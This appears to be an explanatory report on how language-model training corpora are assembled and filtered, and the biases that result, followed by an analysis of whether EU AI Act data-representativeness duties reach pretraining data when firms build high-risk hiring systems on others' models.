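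Outsiders cannot separate these effects in commercial models. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) reports an attempt to get usable text in Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages, from OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results differed between the two models and between the two languages. The authors think the most plausible cause is the amount of each language in the training data, but they could not test this because neither company discloses how much of its training data is in each language.

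## What web corpora contain and what filtering removes

In the example with the tax office and the clinics, the developer decided how many of a million documents would be in dialect. Developers of real web corpora seldom set each group's share directly. The shares result mostly from technical steps that serve other purposes. A crawler fetches pages, a program predicts their language, filters discard text that looks worthless or obscene, and another program deletes copies. Developers then mix what remains with books, code and other material.

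A hypothetical jeweller in Manila has a website in English with a few paragraphs in Tagalog. It is mostly photographs with short product descriptions, and one paragraph offers rings for same-sex weddings.

### What the crawler fetches

Web corpora are usually built from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes a new copy of part of the web about once a month. Its August 2026 archive contains 2.14 billion pages. The crawler works outwards from a list of domains. Common Crawl describes one crawl that started from the home pages of the top 60 million hosts and domains, plus samples from sitemaps, and went at most six links from there.

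A domain's rank determines how many of its pages the crawler samples, as Sebastian Nagel, who worked on the crawls, explained in the project mailing-list thread *Mixture of questions* (2023). The rank comes from harmonic centrality, which is the sum of 1/*d* over all other domains, where *d* is the number of links on the shortest path from the other domain to the one being ranked. For example, 1,000 domains that link directly to a domain add 1,000 to its score, while 1,000 domains two links away add 500.

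The jeweller's site, which has links from a few customers' blogs, would rank low and might contribute one page or none. Common Crawl reports that its April 2026 crawl fetched pages from 35.4 million domains, whereas its map of links for June to August lists 119.7 million. So in a given month, probably more than half of the domains it could find through links supply no text. The Mozilla Foundation concludes that Common Crawl is not a representative sample of the web, and that it favours domains with many incoming links, which makes it less likely to include the sites of digitally marginalised communities.

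Owners can also keep their sites out. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner states which pages crawlers may fetch. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate for C4, a widely used English corpus built from a 2019 crawl. By that estimate, terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4, and sites blocked crawlers completely from 5 per cent, with the better sources affected most.

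Web corpora represent languages very unevenly. Common Crawl (2024) has acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content". In the August 2026 crawl, 122 languages each had less than 0.1 per cent of the pages, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, which uses Common Crawl's statistics. Eight of them, including Cherokee, Kashmiri and Swati, had 0.0000 per cent, the same as the extinct languages Gothic and Sumerian. The 1.7 billion in the title is less reliable than these shares, because Keenable gives speaker numbers for only seven of the 122 languages. For the web as a whole, W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, which counts websites rather than pages, puts English at 49.5 per cent in August 2026 and Spanish, the next language, at 6.0 per cent.

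In *Q2 2026 Update*, Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta (2026), wrote that the dataset should be "representative of the open web" in language, community and culture. The open web is a target population, but it differs from the population of any particular use. Even a perfect sample of it would have a different mix of languages from the jeweller's customers. In practice, Common Crawl is working on coverage by asking communities to donate lists of domains from which to start crawling. Researchers in Qatar gave it 30,000 domains from the Arabic-speaking world.

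### Guessing the language

The next program estimates how likely each page is to be in a given language. C4's builders kept a page only if the tool langdetect put the probability of English at 0.99 or higher.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) investigated whose pages fail such tests. The researchers found 10.3 million websites with a page about their owner in 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023. They used software to extract the owner's interests, occupation and location where that page stated them. They then ran ten filters from published model recipes, including four language detectors, on another randomly chosen page from each site.

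Pages linked to Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely as pages linked to Northern Europe to be among the lowest-scoring for English on one language detector, CLD2. Some of these low-scoring pages were in English but contained many local names, which the detector misidentified as another language. Others did mix languages. Asian pages still had the lowest scores on all four detectors after the researchers controlled for topic and length. The true gap may be larger, because they studied only pages that one of the detectors had already rated as probably English.

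Collections for smaller languages also sometimes wrongly include text in other languages. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to check 205 single-language collections from five public datasets, usually by reading 100 random lines from each. The volunteers marked each line as correct, a wrong translation (where the dataset paired two languages), the wrong language or not language at all. Fifteen of the collections contained no correct lines.

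Two of the five datasets, OSCAR and mC4, hold ordinary text for training language models. In mC4, the multilingual version of C4, 72 per cent of lines were correct when every language counted equally, and 93 per cent when languages were weighted by size. A developer who checks a random sample of the whole dataset will see something close to the second figure, because the worst text is in languages that hardly appear in the sample. The percentages are rough because the volunteers concentrated on the smallest languages and did not speak all of them. They also had instructions to be lenient, so the true quality may be worse.

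### Rules and classifiers for quality

Web pages contain a lot of menus, spam and fragments, so developers filter them with rules. The rules for Gopher, a 2021 language model from DeepMind, set limits on a document's length, repetition and symbols, and require common English words such as "the" and "of". Lucy and colleagues found that these rules removed 19 per cent of pages from sites about law and 47 per cent from sites about women's fashion. Among people who stated an occupation, counsellors lost 16 per cent of their pages and jewellery designers 42 per cent. Many of the low-scoring pages list products and probably relied on pictures, which text extraction discards.

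These rules are still in use. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German model, adapts C4's line filters to German and notes that the makers of several recent corpora use rules modelled on C4's or Gopher's.

A second kind of filter is a classifier trained to distinguish reference texts that the developer considers good from ordinary web pages. Lucy and colleagues rebuilt four of these classifiers and tried two cut-offs, keeping only the top-scoring tenth of pages or removing only the bottom tenth. If topic and occupation made no difference, every figure in the table would be about 10 per cent.

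| Reference texts | Example of use | Topic with the largest share kept in the top tenth | Occupation with the largest share in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit, books | GPT-3 | News and media, 27% | Home inspector, 33% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | The Pile, an open corpus | News and media, 32% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | LLaMA | News and media, 28% | Quilter, 25% |
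| Wikipedia | Part of GPT-3's and PaLM's reference texts | Research and universities, 26% | Wedding planner, 21% |

The classifiers therefore work partly as topic filters. If a developer uses either of the first two and later sells the model to a chain of estate agents, the filter will have removed a disproportionate share of the text that estate agents write. Individuals did better than organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Pages from less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, and there was no significant link between scores and a country's wealth. An earlier study they cite found that GPT-3's filter gave higher ratings to high-school newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

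Some recent corpora replace the reference texts with the judgement of another language model. For a 90-billion-token Hindi corpus, *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B to rate documents for educational relevance and toxicity, then trained small classifiers to imitate its ratings. A wedding planner's page might score no better on educational relevance than on resemblance to Wikipedia. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that its quality filter, which measures how much a text resembles the Somali Wikipedia, gives lower scores to news with many Somali names. *DunbaaBERT* (2026) left most of the web text in its Urdu corpus as it was to keep its variety, and accepted that this probably meant keeping some duplicates and malformed lines.

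### Blocklists

C4's builders also deleted every page containing any word from a public list of obscene words, originally written to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published C4 in three versions that show the effect of each filtering stage.

| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pages identified as English | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
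| After the quality rules | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed 7.6 per cent of the remaining documents but 21 per cent of the tokens. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic, and only 31 per cent fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed, and some of these were about same-sex marriage. The list includes the word "sex", so the jeweller's page could be removed because of its paragraph about weddings.

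The researchers also estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English and 7.2 per cent of other documents. In the finished corpus, 97.8 per cent of documents were in White-aligned English and 0.07 per cent in African American English.

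The blocklist does little to explain why that last figure is so low. If the roughly 256,000 documents in African American English that remain (0.07 per cent of 365 million) are 58 per cent of the original number, there were about 440,000 before the blocklist, or 0.11 per cent of the 395 million documents at that stage. Pages identified as African American English were already very rare, perhaps because people publish few of them, because the crawler missed them or the earlier filters removed them, or because a model trained on tweets does not recognise the dialect in longer prose. Dodge and colleagues advise developers not to use blocklists. Dropping this one would have been fairer, but the corpus would still have been almost as unrepresentative of how Americans speak.

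### Duplicates, and what stays in

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools for counting and searching very large datasets and ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data, had an exact copy elsewhere in the corpus, as did more than 60 per cent of those in the Pile, whose makers had repeated some sources on purpose. Removing the extra copies would cut the number of documents in the Pile by about 35 per cent, because one copy of each text would stay. The Pile's 139 million duplicated documents contain 64.6 million different texts, so about 74 million of its 211 million documents would be deleted.

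Much of the text that deduplication removes is useless, such as login notices and citation templates. But deduplication also changes proportions, because a text copied by a hundred sites counts a hundred times before it and once afterwards. Neither count is obviously right for a corpus meant to represent what people write or read. Elazar and colleagues did not sort the duplicates by who wrote them, so their audit gives no removal rates by group like those available for blocklists and quality filters.

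They also found a lot that filtering had missed. An automatic classifier marked between 1 and 16.5 per cent of documents as toxic, depending on the corpus. They estimated that the English part of mC4 contained 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers, though the phone number estimate is rough because only two thirds of the matches they checked by hand were phone numbers. They looked for 82 test datasets in four of the corpora, and 15 of the datasets had at least 5 per cent of their questions in one of those corpora. A model trained on such a corpus may have seen the questions, so its score may overstate its ability.

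### Mixing in books, code and synthetic text

Developers then mix the filtered web text with text from other sources. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), which compares 17 models, reports that GPT-3's training data were 82 per cent web text, 16 per cent books and 3 per cent Wikipedia. Web pages made up only 38 per cent of the data for GPT-J, an open model, with 28 per cent academic text and 13 per cent code. Developers do choose the proportions at this step, but usually by type of source rather than by group of people. Those who want to balance languages may not have enough text. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026), which presents a corpus and model for South Africa's eleven official written languages, reports a trial that capped English and Afrikaans at 25 per cent each. The developers went back to the natural proportions to keep as much good text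 as possible.

Machine-made text enters training data both by accident and on purpose. The website that contributed the most tokens to C4 was Google's patent search, which contains machine translations of foreign patents, some of them from scanned paper. Developers now also generate training text with other models, so no member of the target population wrote it. As the earlier experiment with machine-translated Indonesian and Tamil showed, a model can learn much of a language from such text and still have gaps in tasks that depend on culture.

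Common Corpus, which Langlais and colleagues assembled, contains about 2 trillion tokens of text and code that are out of copyright or under open licences. Its six collections cover government, culture, science, the web, code and semantic data, and nine languages have at least 10 billion tokens each. The team found less than 2 per cent of pages in common between it and the top 1,000 domains of FineWeb, a large filtered web corpus. Two small models they trained on it did about as well as others of their size.

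But choosing by licence also favours some people over others. The cultural collection contains works whose copyright has expired, many of them from the nineteenth century or earlier, and the legal documents come mostly from the EU and the US. The jeweller would probably be missing because her website is recent and she has never given it a licence. Common Corpus is also small compared with the 14 to 36 trillion tokens used to train recent models such as Llama 4 and Qwen 3.

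### Changing the mixture changes the model

The audits count what is in a corpus. Researchers test how much the contents matter with ablations, experiments that remove one component and measure the difference. For *A Pretrainer's Guide*, Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on altered versions of C4 and the Pile, then fine-tuned them to answer questions and tested them in several fields. The table shows the percentage change in score relative to a model trained on the unaltered corpus. The filter results are for C4, and the results for missing sources are for the Pile.

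| Change to the corpus | Data left | All questions | About books | Biomedical | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light quality filter | 91% | +2.5 | −2.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 |
| Strict quality filter | 46% | +0.7 | −6.7 | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| Strict toxicity filter | 61% | −2.7 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| No Common Crawl | 73% | −4.8 | −2.9 | −4.6 | −5.9 |
| No books | 93% | −2.7 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| No PubMed (medical papers) | 85% | −1.2 | +3.9 | −5.8 | −1.5 |
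| No academic papers | 87% | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +2.2 |

The model trained without medical papers did much worse on medical questions, as a drafter of Article 10 would expect. Removing books or academic papers did not have the expected effect. The model without academic papers did slightly better on academic questions, while the one without Common Crawl did much worse, perhaps because the web already covers many academic topics. The sources differ in size and each row comes from a single model, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, an inspector who found a source missing from a corpus could not safely conclude that the model would be weak in the field that source covers.

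Filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce it but worse at recognising it, which is a disadvantage for content moderation. Longpre and colleagues also trained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and found that scores fell the further the corpus was in time from the test data, whether it was older or newer. Fine-tuning on data from the same year as the test did not make up the loss.

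Later experiments, including those already described on documents that resemble exam questions and on the share of English, also found that composition matters. In a less controlled case, *Made in Hungary* (Osváth, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) retested Racka-4B, a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers had trained further with Hungarian text. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, its spelling score rose from 94.8 to 97.6, but its scores fell from 90.8 to 60.6 for avoiding toxic output and from 99.8 to 73.0 for staying faithful to a source. The researchers could not tell whether the data, the training method or the lack of later safety training caused the declines.

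### Corpora that outsiders cannot check

The audits above depend on corpora that anyone can download, or on filters described well enough for others to rebuild. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) released an open corpus of three trillion tokens and the tools for making it. They point out that companies rarely describe the data behind commercial models, and that even open models often come without their training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the provenance of pretraining data "complex, layered, and opaque".

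*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists 23 families of models and marks 21 as having versions with open weights, meaning that the developer has published the learned parameters. Anyone can download these versions, but nobody can tell from the parameters how many pages of Swati, for example, were in the training data.

Lucy and colleagues also tested their ten filters one at a time, whereas developers apply several in sequence. For most leading commercial models, outsiders do not know which filters the company used, in what order or with what cut-offs, so they cannot repeat these audits or even estimate the odds that the jeweller's page got into the training data.

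## Who must meet the data requirement when a system is built on someone else's model

An employer who pays for access to a commercial language model knows as little about its training data as the researchers who audit web corpora. Suppose the Portuguese retailer replaces the classifier it built with such a model and instructs it to score each application against the job advertisement. The purpose, the applicants and the risk to someone over 55 are the same as before. But the retailer has never seen the training data, and the company that collected them did not have this use in mind.

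During the negotiations on the AI Act, EU legislators drafted two different data duties for that company. They enacted neither.

### How a data duty became a duty to document

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. National governments in the Council of the EU agreed their own version on 6 December 2022. Under it, a general-purpose system that might serve as a high-risk system, or as part of one, would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, including the one on data. The Commission would first have adapted those requirements in a separate act to account for technical feasibility. A provider would have been exempt if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses, provided it did this in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse.

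The European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023. Article 28b applied to "foundation models" by name, including open-source ones. It would have allowed developers to use only datasets under suitable data governance, which meant above all checking whether the sources were suitable, looking for biases and mitigating them. It did not require the data to be representative, so developers would not have had to specify what the data should represent.

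*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024), a guide to the Act by computer scientists and lawyers, attributes the rules on general-purpose AI to the unexpected arrival of large language models in late 2022. That explains Parliament's text better than the Council's. Ministers agreed on the Council's text six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so officials must have drafted most of it earlier.

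The negotiators who settled the final text in December 2023 dropped both approaches and wrote a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give other documentation to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. None of these duties sets a standard for the composition of the training data.

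The chapter has applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce it, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What the developer must write down

Annex XI of the Act lists what goes into the file that authorities can request but the public cannot see. Annex XII, which differs from Annex XI most in its data requirements, lists what a developer must give to firms that build on its model.

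| Information about the data | Annex XI, for authorities | Annex XII, for downstream firms |
|---|---|---|
| Type and provenance | Yes | Yes |
| Curation methods, such as filtering | Yes | Yes |
| Number of data points, scope, main characteristics | Yes | No |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources | Yes | No |
| Methods to detect identifiable biases | Yes | No |

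Neither annex requires the data to be representative. Annex XI comes closest in the last two rows, which cover the suitability of sources and bias, as does Parliament's Article 28b. Parliament's version would have required developers to check for these problems and address them, whereas Annex XI requires them only to describe their checks "where applicable". A developer can therefore satisfy the annex by accurately describing a weak check, without acting on the results.

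The retailer would receive the Annex XII file and might learn from it that the training text came from web crawls and licensed books and that the developer filtered out duplicates and spam. The file need not include the share of text in Portuguese or how the developer looked for age bias.

The retailer can argue for more information, because Annex XII is only a minimum. Article 53 also requires the documentation to give downstream firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. However, the same provision protects the developer's trade secrets, and Hermanns and colleagues expected most developers to share as little as possible. The voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 includes a standard documentation form. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi,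 Tramacere and colleagues (2026) conclude that the form largely keeps to the division between the two annexes and does not close the gap.

The EU AI Act exempts some open-source developers from preparing the technical documentation for regulators (Annex XI) and the information for firms that build on their models (Annex XII). To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and information on its use. Models with systemic risk do not qualify, and the Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of training content. A firm that builds on an exempt model can therefore inspect every parameter, but Article 53 gives it no right to the Annex XII information about the data.

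### Does Article 10 reach the pretraining corpus?

The retailer is still the provider of a high-risk system and subject to Article 10. It is less clear what Article 10 requires of the retailer, and lawyers can defend two answers.

On the testing-only reading, a firm that trains nothing has to meet the data requirements only for its testing data. Punzi and colleagues take this approach in their checklist for a hiring system. The checklist refers to testing data where Article 10 refers to datasets, and it marks the description of training data required by the Act's documentation rules as "not applicable". The basis in the Act would be Article 10(6), which limits the requirements to testing data for systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models", although the checklist has no entry for that paragraph.

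On the all-data reading, the system's purpose sets the standard for every dataset behind it, whoever collected the data. Hermanns and colleagues argue for this using an invented system called AutoRa, which ranks university applicants. AutoRa repeatedly prompts a general-purpose model to judge whether one candidate is less suited than another, and builds a ranking from the answers. In their view, Article 10 applies in the same way whether or not a system is built on a general-purpose model. AutoRa's provider would have to examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take countermeasures. They doubt that it could, because it lacks the means to check the data. The provider has also fine-tuned the model on five years of the admission board's decisions, so it has done some training and could not rely on paragraph 6 anyway. Their argument about purpose would extend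 to a firm that does no training, but they don't discuss that case.

The wording of the two paragraphs at first seems to favour the all-data reading. Paragraph 1 covers high-risk systems "which make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data". A ranking system that contains a language model uses such techniques, whoever trained the model. Paragraph 6 repeats most of the phrase, so it seems to cover the remaining systems, which contain no trained model.

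But paragraph 6 begins "For the development of", and the retailer's development work consists of writing instructions and testing. Paragraph 1 adds that the quality criteria apply "whenever such data sets are used", and a firm that only writes instructions for a finished model uses no training set. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* also supplies an argument against its own position. It concludes that software following rules written entirely by people is not AI under the Act, and describes a purely logic-based system that is AI as hard to imagine. If the paper is right, the points formula that the retailer might have written by hand would fall outside the Act. Paragraph 6 would then have almost nothing to govern unless it covers firms that build on other people's models, and courts are reluctant to read a provision in a way that leaves it without effect.

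A firm faced with the all-data reading might turn to the last sentence of Article 10(3), which allows datasets to have the required characteristics in combination. Suppose the retailer fine-tuned the model on its 50,000 past applications, at about 1,000 tokens each. If "combination" means pooling the data and counting tokens, the fine-tuning doesn't help, because a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would outnumber the applications' 50 million by 300,000 to one. If it means that one dataset may supply what another lacks, the clause is more useful, because the applications contain the Portuguese CVs and diplomas that the web corpus is short of.

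Even then, Hermanns and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning secures compliance, because it is hard to determine what a model retains from its earlier training. The clause also covers only the characteristics in paragraph 3. Paragraph 2, which requires practices concerning the data's origin, underlying assumptions and possible biases, has no such clause. A downstream firm cannot do any of this for a closed corpus, however good its own data are.

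If the retailer skips fine-tuning, its test set is a doubtful substitute for the missing half of the combination. The wording might just allow it, but a test set shows where a model goes wrong and does not train it.

Both readings have awkward results. On the testing-only reading, the retailer had to document every label when it trained a small classifier on its own records, but it no longer has that duty once it switches to a model trained on trillions of tokens that it cannot inspect. It also has a reason not to fine-tune, because the first training run on suitable local data would take it out of paragraph 6. On the all-data reading, hardly any firm could lawfully put a closed model into a high-risk system. Yet the legislators plainly expected firms to do so, since the Act's list of technical documentation includes the use of third parties' pretrained systems and Article 25 regulates the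 contracts for them. Hermanns and colleagues accept that their reading makes general-purpose models hard to use and could stifle innovation, but they argue that a law limiting each firm's duty to the parts it built itself would not protect people well enough.

For a firm that trains nothing, the testing-only reading is the stronger of the two, mainly because it gives paragraph 6 some effect and requires something the firm can do. A firm that fine-tunes has a weaker case, because paragraph 1 clearly covers its fine-tuning data and the firm would need a further argument that the requirement stops there. The Commission has announced guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, and these guidelines may adopt one of the readings, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

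### A bank's hiring system

Punzi and colleagues, several of whom work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, set out the testing-only approach in a detailed checklist. They developed it with compliance staff and software developers at a partner bank. The recruitment system they consider exists only as a design. It would extract information from CVs and job descriptions, convert the text into lists of numbers that a computer can compare, score each candidate against the job, and produce a shortlist. Recruiters would make the final decision. Several of the automated steps would use another company's language model without further training.

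Their toolkit turns Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, and the annex on technical documentation, into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Each item has between one and 22 questions, about five on average. The aim is to show that every item is satisfied. The researchers have not yet tested the toolkit with users.

The bank can answer most of the Article 10 questions itself, since they concern its own test data. One is whether the test data are diverse enough in gender, age, ethnicity, disability and type of job to reveal differences in performance. The next is whether the groups are in proportion to the expected applicants. Since the first requires coverage and the second a proportional match, a bank with few older applicants will have to use two test sets or weighting to answer both. Other questions are whether the bank treats similar qualifications from different countries as equivalent, whether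 the test sample is large enough to analyse group by group, and how the system handles CVs written with AI.

A firm that does no training can use all its data for testing. The retailer no longer has to divide its 1,000 applicants over 55 between training and testing, so the margin of error for suitable older applicants falls from 8 percentage points to about 5.

The test data can still depend on the bought-in model. If the model extracts information from the CVs and misreads foreign diplomas, a test set made from its extracts will contain the same mistakes, even though the number of foreign applicants in it will look adequate. The toolkit includes questions about this, such as what documentation the supplier has provided on how its component transforms the data. A careful bank would compare a sample of extracts with the original CVs.

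Questions about the model itself are harder. For the scoring step, Punzi and colleagues list examples of evidence and mark those that a firm could gather only with an open model, or could gather more fully with one. The table shows four of them.

| What the firm has to explain | Evidence available with a closed model | What an open model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of a CV predict performance (Article 10) | Prompt templates; tests that delete parts of a CV and compare scores | Analysis of how much each feature counts |
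| How the system computes a score (technical documentation) | The supplier's model card, a short public description; reasons for the choice of metrics | The scoring algorithm |
| Characteristics and limits of the data (Article 13) | Description of the CVs expected; groups and languages in the tests; model card | Description of the preprocessing |
| How recruiters can interpret a score (Article 14) | Explanation methods applied to the output | Explanation methods applied to the model's internal representations |

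They also list benchmark results, periodic tests and reports of errors after model changes as evidence from open models. A firm can also run most such tests on a closed model by paying for access, but it cannot stop the supplier from changing the model between tests. The toolkit includes a question about how firms that use a remote service keep such changes from producing inconsistent results.

Punzi and colleagues do not count how many of the 488 questions a firm cannot answer when it builds on a closed model, but there are clearly some. The firm cannot explain the whole computation of a score, including the subtasks that third-party components perform. Nor can it reliably identify, with evidence, which demographic, linguistic or cultural groups the system is not trained to handle properly. Its tests may show that the model scores some group badly, but not whether the training data lacked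 that group or misrepresented it.

An open model does not solve this last problem unless its developer has also released the training corpus, which few developers do. Openness does help the bank explain a score to a recruiter, who can then explain it to a rejected applicant. The Act gives that applicant a right to a clear account of the system's role. The toolkit marks the training-data entry as not applicable, so under the all-data reading a bank could complete the Article 10 checklist and still break the law.

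In its bias questions, the toolkit cites Article 10(5) for the permission to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, but the July 2026 amendment moved that permission to Article 4a. One condition is still that no other party may receive the data. Because every test of a closed model runs on the supplier's or a cloud company's servers, the bank would have to keep applicants' answers about their origin on its own machines, send only the CVs, and match scores to answers afterwards.

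If the retailer bought a complete hiring system instead, the seller would be the provider and the retailer a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system. Under Article 26(4), a deployer must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. A single CV probably can't be representative of anything, so the duty makes more sense for material the deployer supplies for every decision, such as past successful applications that the system compares with new ones.

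### Assistants sold for every purpose

The retailer's purpose is narrow and easy to state, unlike that of a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which the Act classes as a general-purpose AI system. The rules for high-risk systems depend on intended purpose, which for a general assistant is whatever its provider writes down. Hermanns and colleagues therefore concluded in 2024 that an assistant is high-risk only if its provider designates at least one high-risk purpose. They noted that a provider could avoid the requirements by wording the assistant's stated purposes carefully.

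The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose a stricter approach in paragraph 12. It applies where the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service or advertising present a product as suitable for many settings and tasks, without restricting it or consistently ruling out high-risk uses. High-risk uses would then count as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service would not help a provider whose marketing promotes them. The limits have to be clear, concrete and the same in all the provider's materials.

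Under paragraph 12 of the draft, a provider that doesn't address high-risk uses has in effect included them in the intended purpose. The Commission can point to the Act's definition of intended purpose, which takes sales material into account. But two paragraphs earlier, the draft describes reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose. A provider could object that paragraph 12 relies on foreseeability to include uses that the Act excludes from the intended purpose.

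If a company trains its own model, builds an assistant on it and advertises the assistant for any task at work, paragraph 12 makes the assistant a high-risk system. Because the company trained the model, Article 10 covers the training, validation and testing data. These data must be sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose, which includes ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers, marking exams and helping officials assess asylum claims. Each use has its own target population, and a corpus that matches one will generally fail to match another, as the example of the tax office and the clinics showed. Article 10(4) would also require the data to take account of the particular setting of each use in each country where the company offers the assistant.

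The company could try to comply through the combination clause, using one pretraining corpus for everything and separate fine-tuning and test sets for each high-risk use. This would be expensive but conceivable if there were an agreed list of uses. It would turn a general assistant into a set of specialised products that share a model. An inspector could still judge whether the corpus itself was representative only by looking at which gaps the additional datasets filled.

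The outcome would be different for a company that does not train the model. Microsoft's Copilot, for instance, uses OpenAI's GPT. If Microsoft did no training of its own, then on the testing-only reading it would need only representative test data for each high-risk use. OpenAI, offering ChatGPT on the same model, would also need a representative training corpus. Two assistants with the same strengths and faults would face different requirements because only OpenAI trained the model.

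Most providers would probably choose to exclude high-risk uses clearly and everywhere, as paragraph 12 allows. The duty then moves to the customer. Under Article 25(1), an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. If a personnel manager at the retailer has staff paste CVs into a general assistant to rank them, the company could become the provider of a high-risk system even if nobody there writes any code.

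Article 25(2) obliges the original provider to cooperate with the new provider. The July 2026 amendment made that duty more specific, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The original provider must provide enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, for example for testing. None of these duties apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that takes the assistant out of the high-risk category therefore also removes the customer's right to help.

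The European Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for guidelines on the subject. It does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December, and even a final version will not bind the courts.

### When fine-tuning makes a firm a model provider

A firm that modifies someone else's model may also take on the duties of a model provider. Under non-binding Commission guidelines from July 2025, it becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, as may happen with a closed model, it instead uses a third of the Act's own thresholds, which are 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 10²³ otherwise.

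Few firms will come close to the threshold. For a model of a given size, the computing power used in training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed. If the original developer processed 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion. Running the retailer's 50,000 applications through the model three times comes to 150 million tokens, or about 1/33,000 of the threshold.

A firm that did cross the threshold would have to meet the Article 53 duties for its modification. If the modified model had systemic risk, the firm would also have to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It would have to document the data it added, but none of these duties would require those data to be representative. Article 10 applies regardless of how much computing power the training uses. The retailer's 50,000 applications must therefore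 meet the full test because it is training a model for a high-risk system, even though the Commission's guidelines do not treat it as a model provider.

Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Hermanns and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened a language model's safeguards. In *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2026), Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg propose a test that combines a threshold for computing power with an assessment of whether the modification introduces or increases risks. This test would catch a harmful modification that used little computing power, but it would be harder to apply, because a firm can estimate its computing power before it starts and may discover the risks only afterwards.

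### Contracts under Article 25

A firm like the retailer, which neither trains a model nor receives the Annex XI file, can get information only through a contract. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give, so that the provider can fully comply with the Act. The current wording names AI models among those components. The paragraph does not list the required information, but the provider's obligations under the Act include Article 10.

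On the all-data reading, the retailer would need the contract to cover the corpus's origin, its composition by language and group, and the developer's checks for bias, which is roughly the information Annex XI reserves for the authorities. On the testing-only reading, the retailer needs much less, but it could sensibly ask for advance notice of changes to the model, any results the developer has by language and group, and a statement on whether the model is suitable for hiring. Punzi and colleagues think that model developers should state clearly whether their models suit a high-risk use, and on what conditions.

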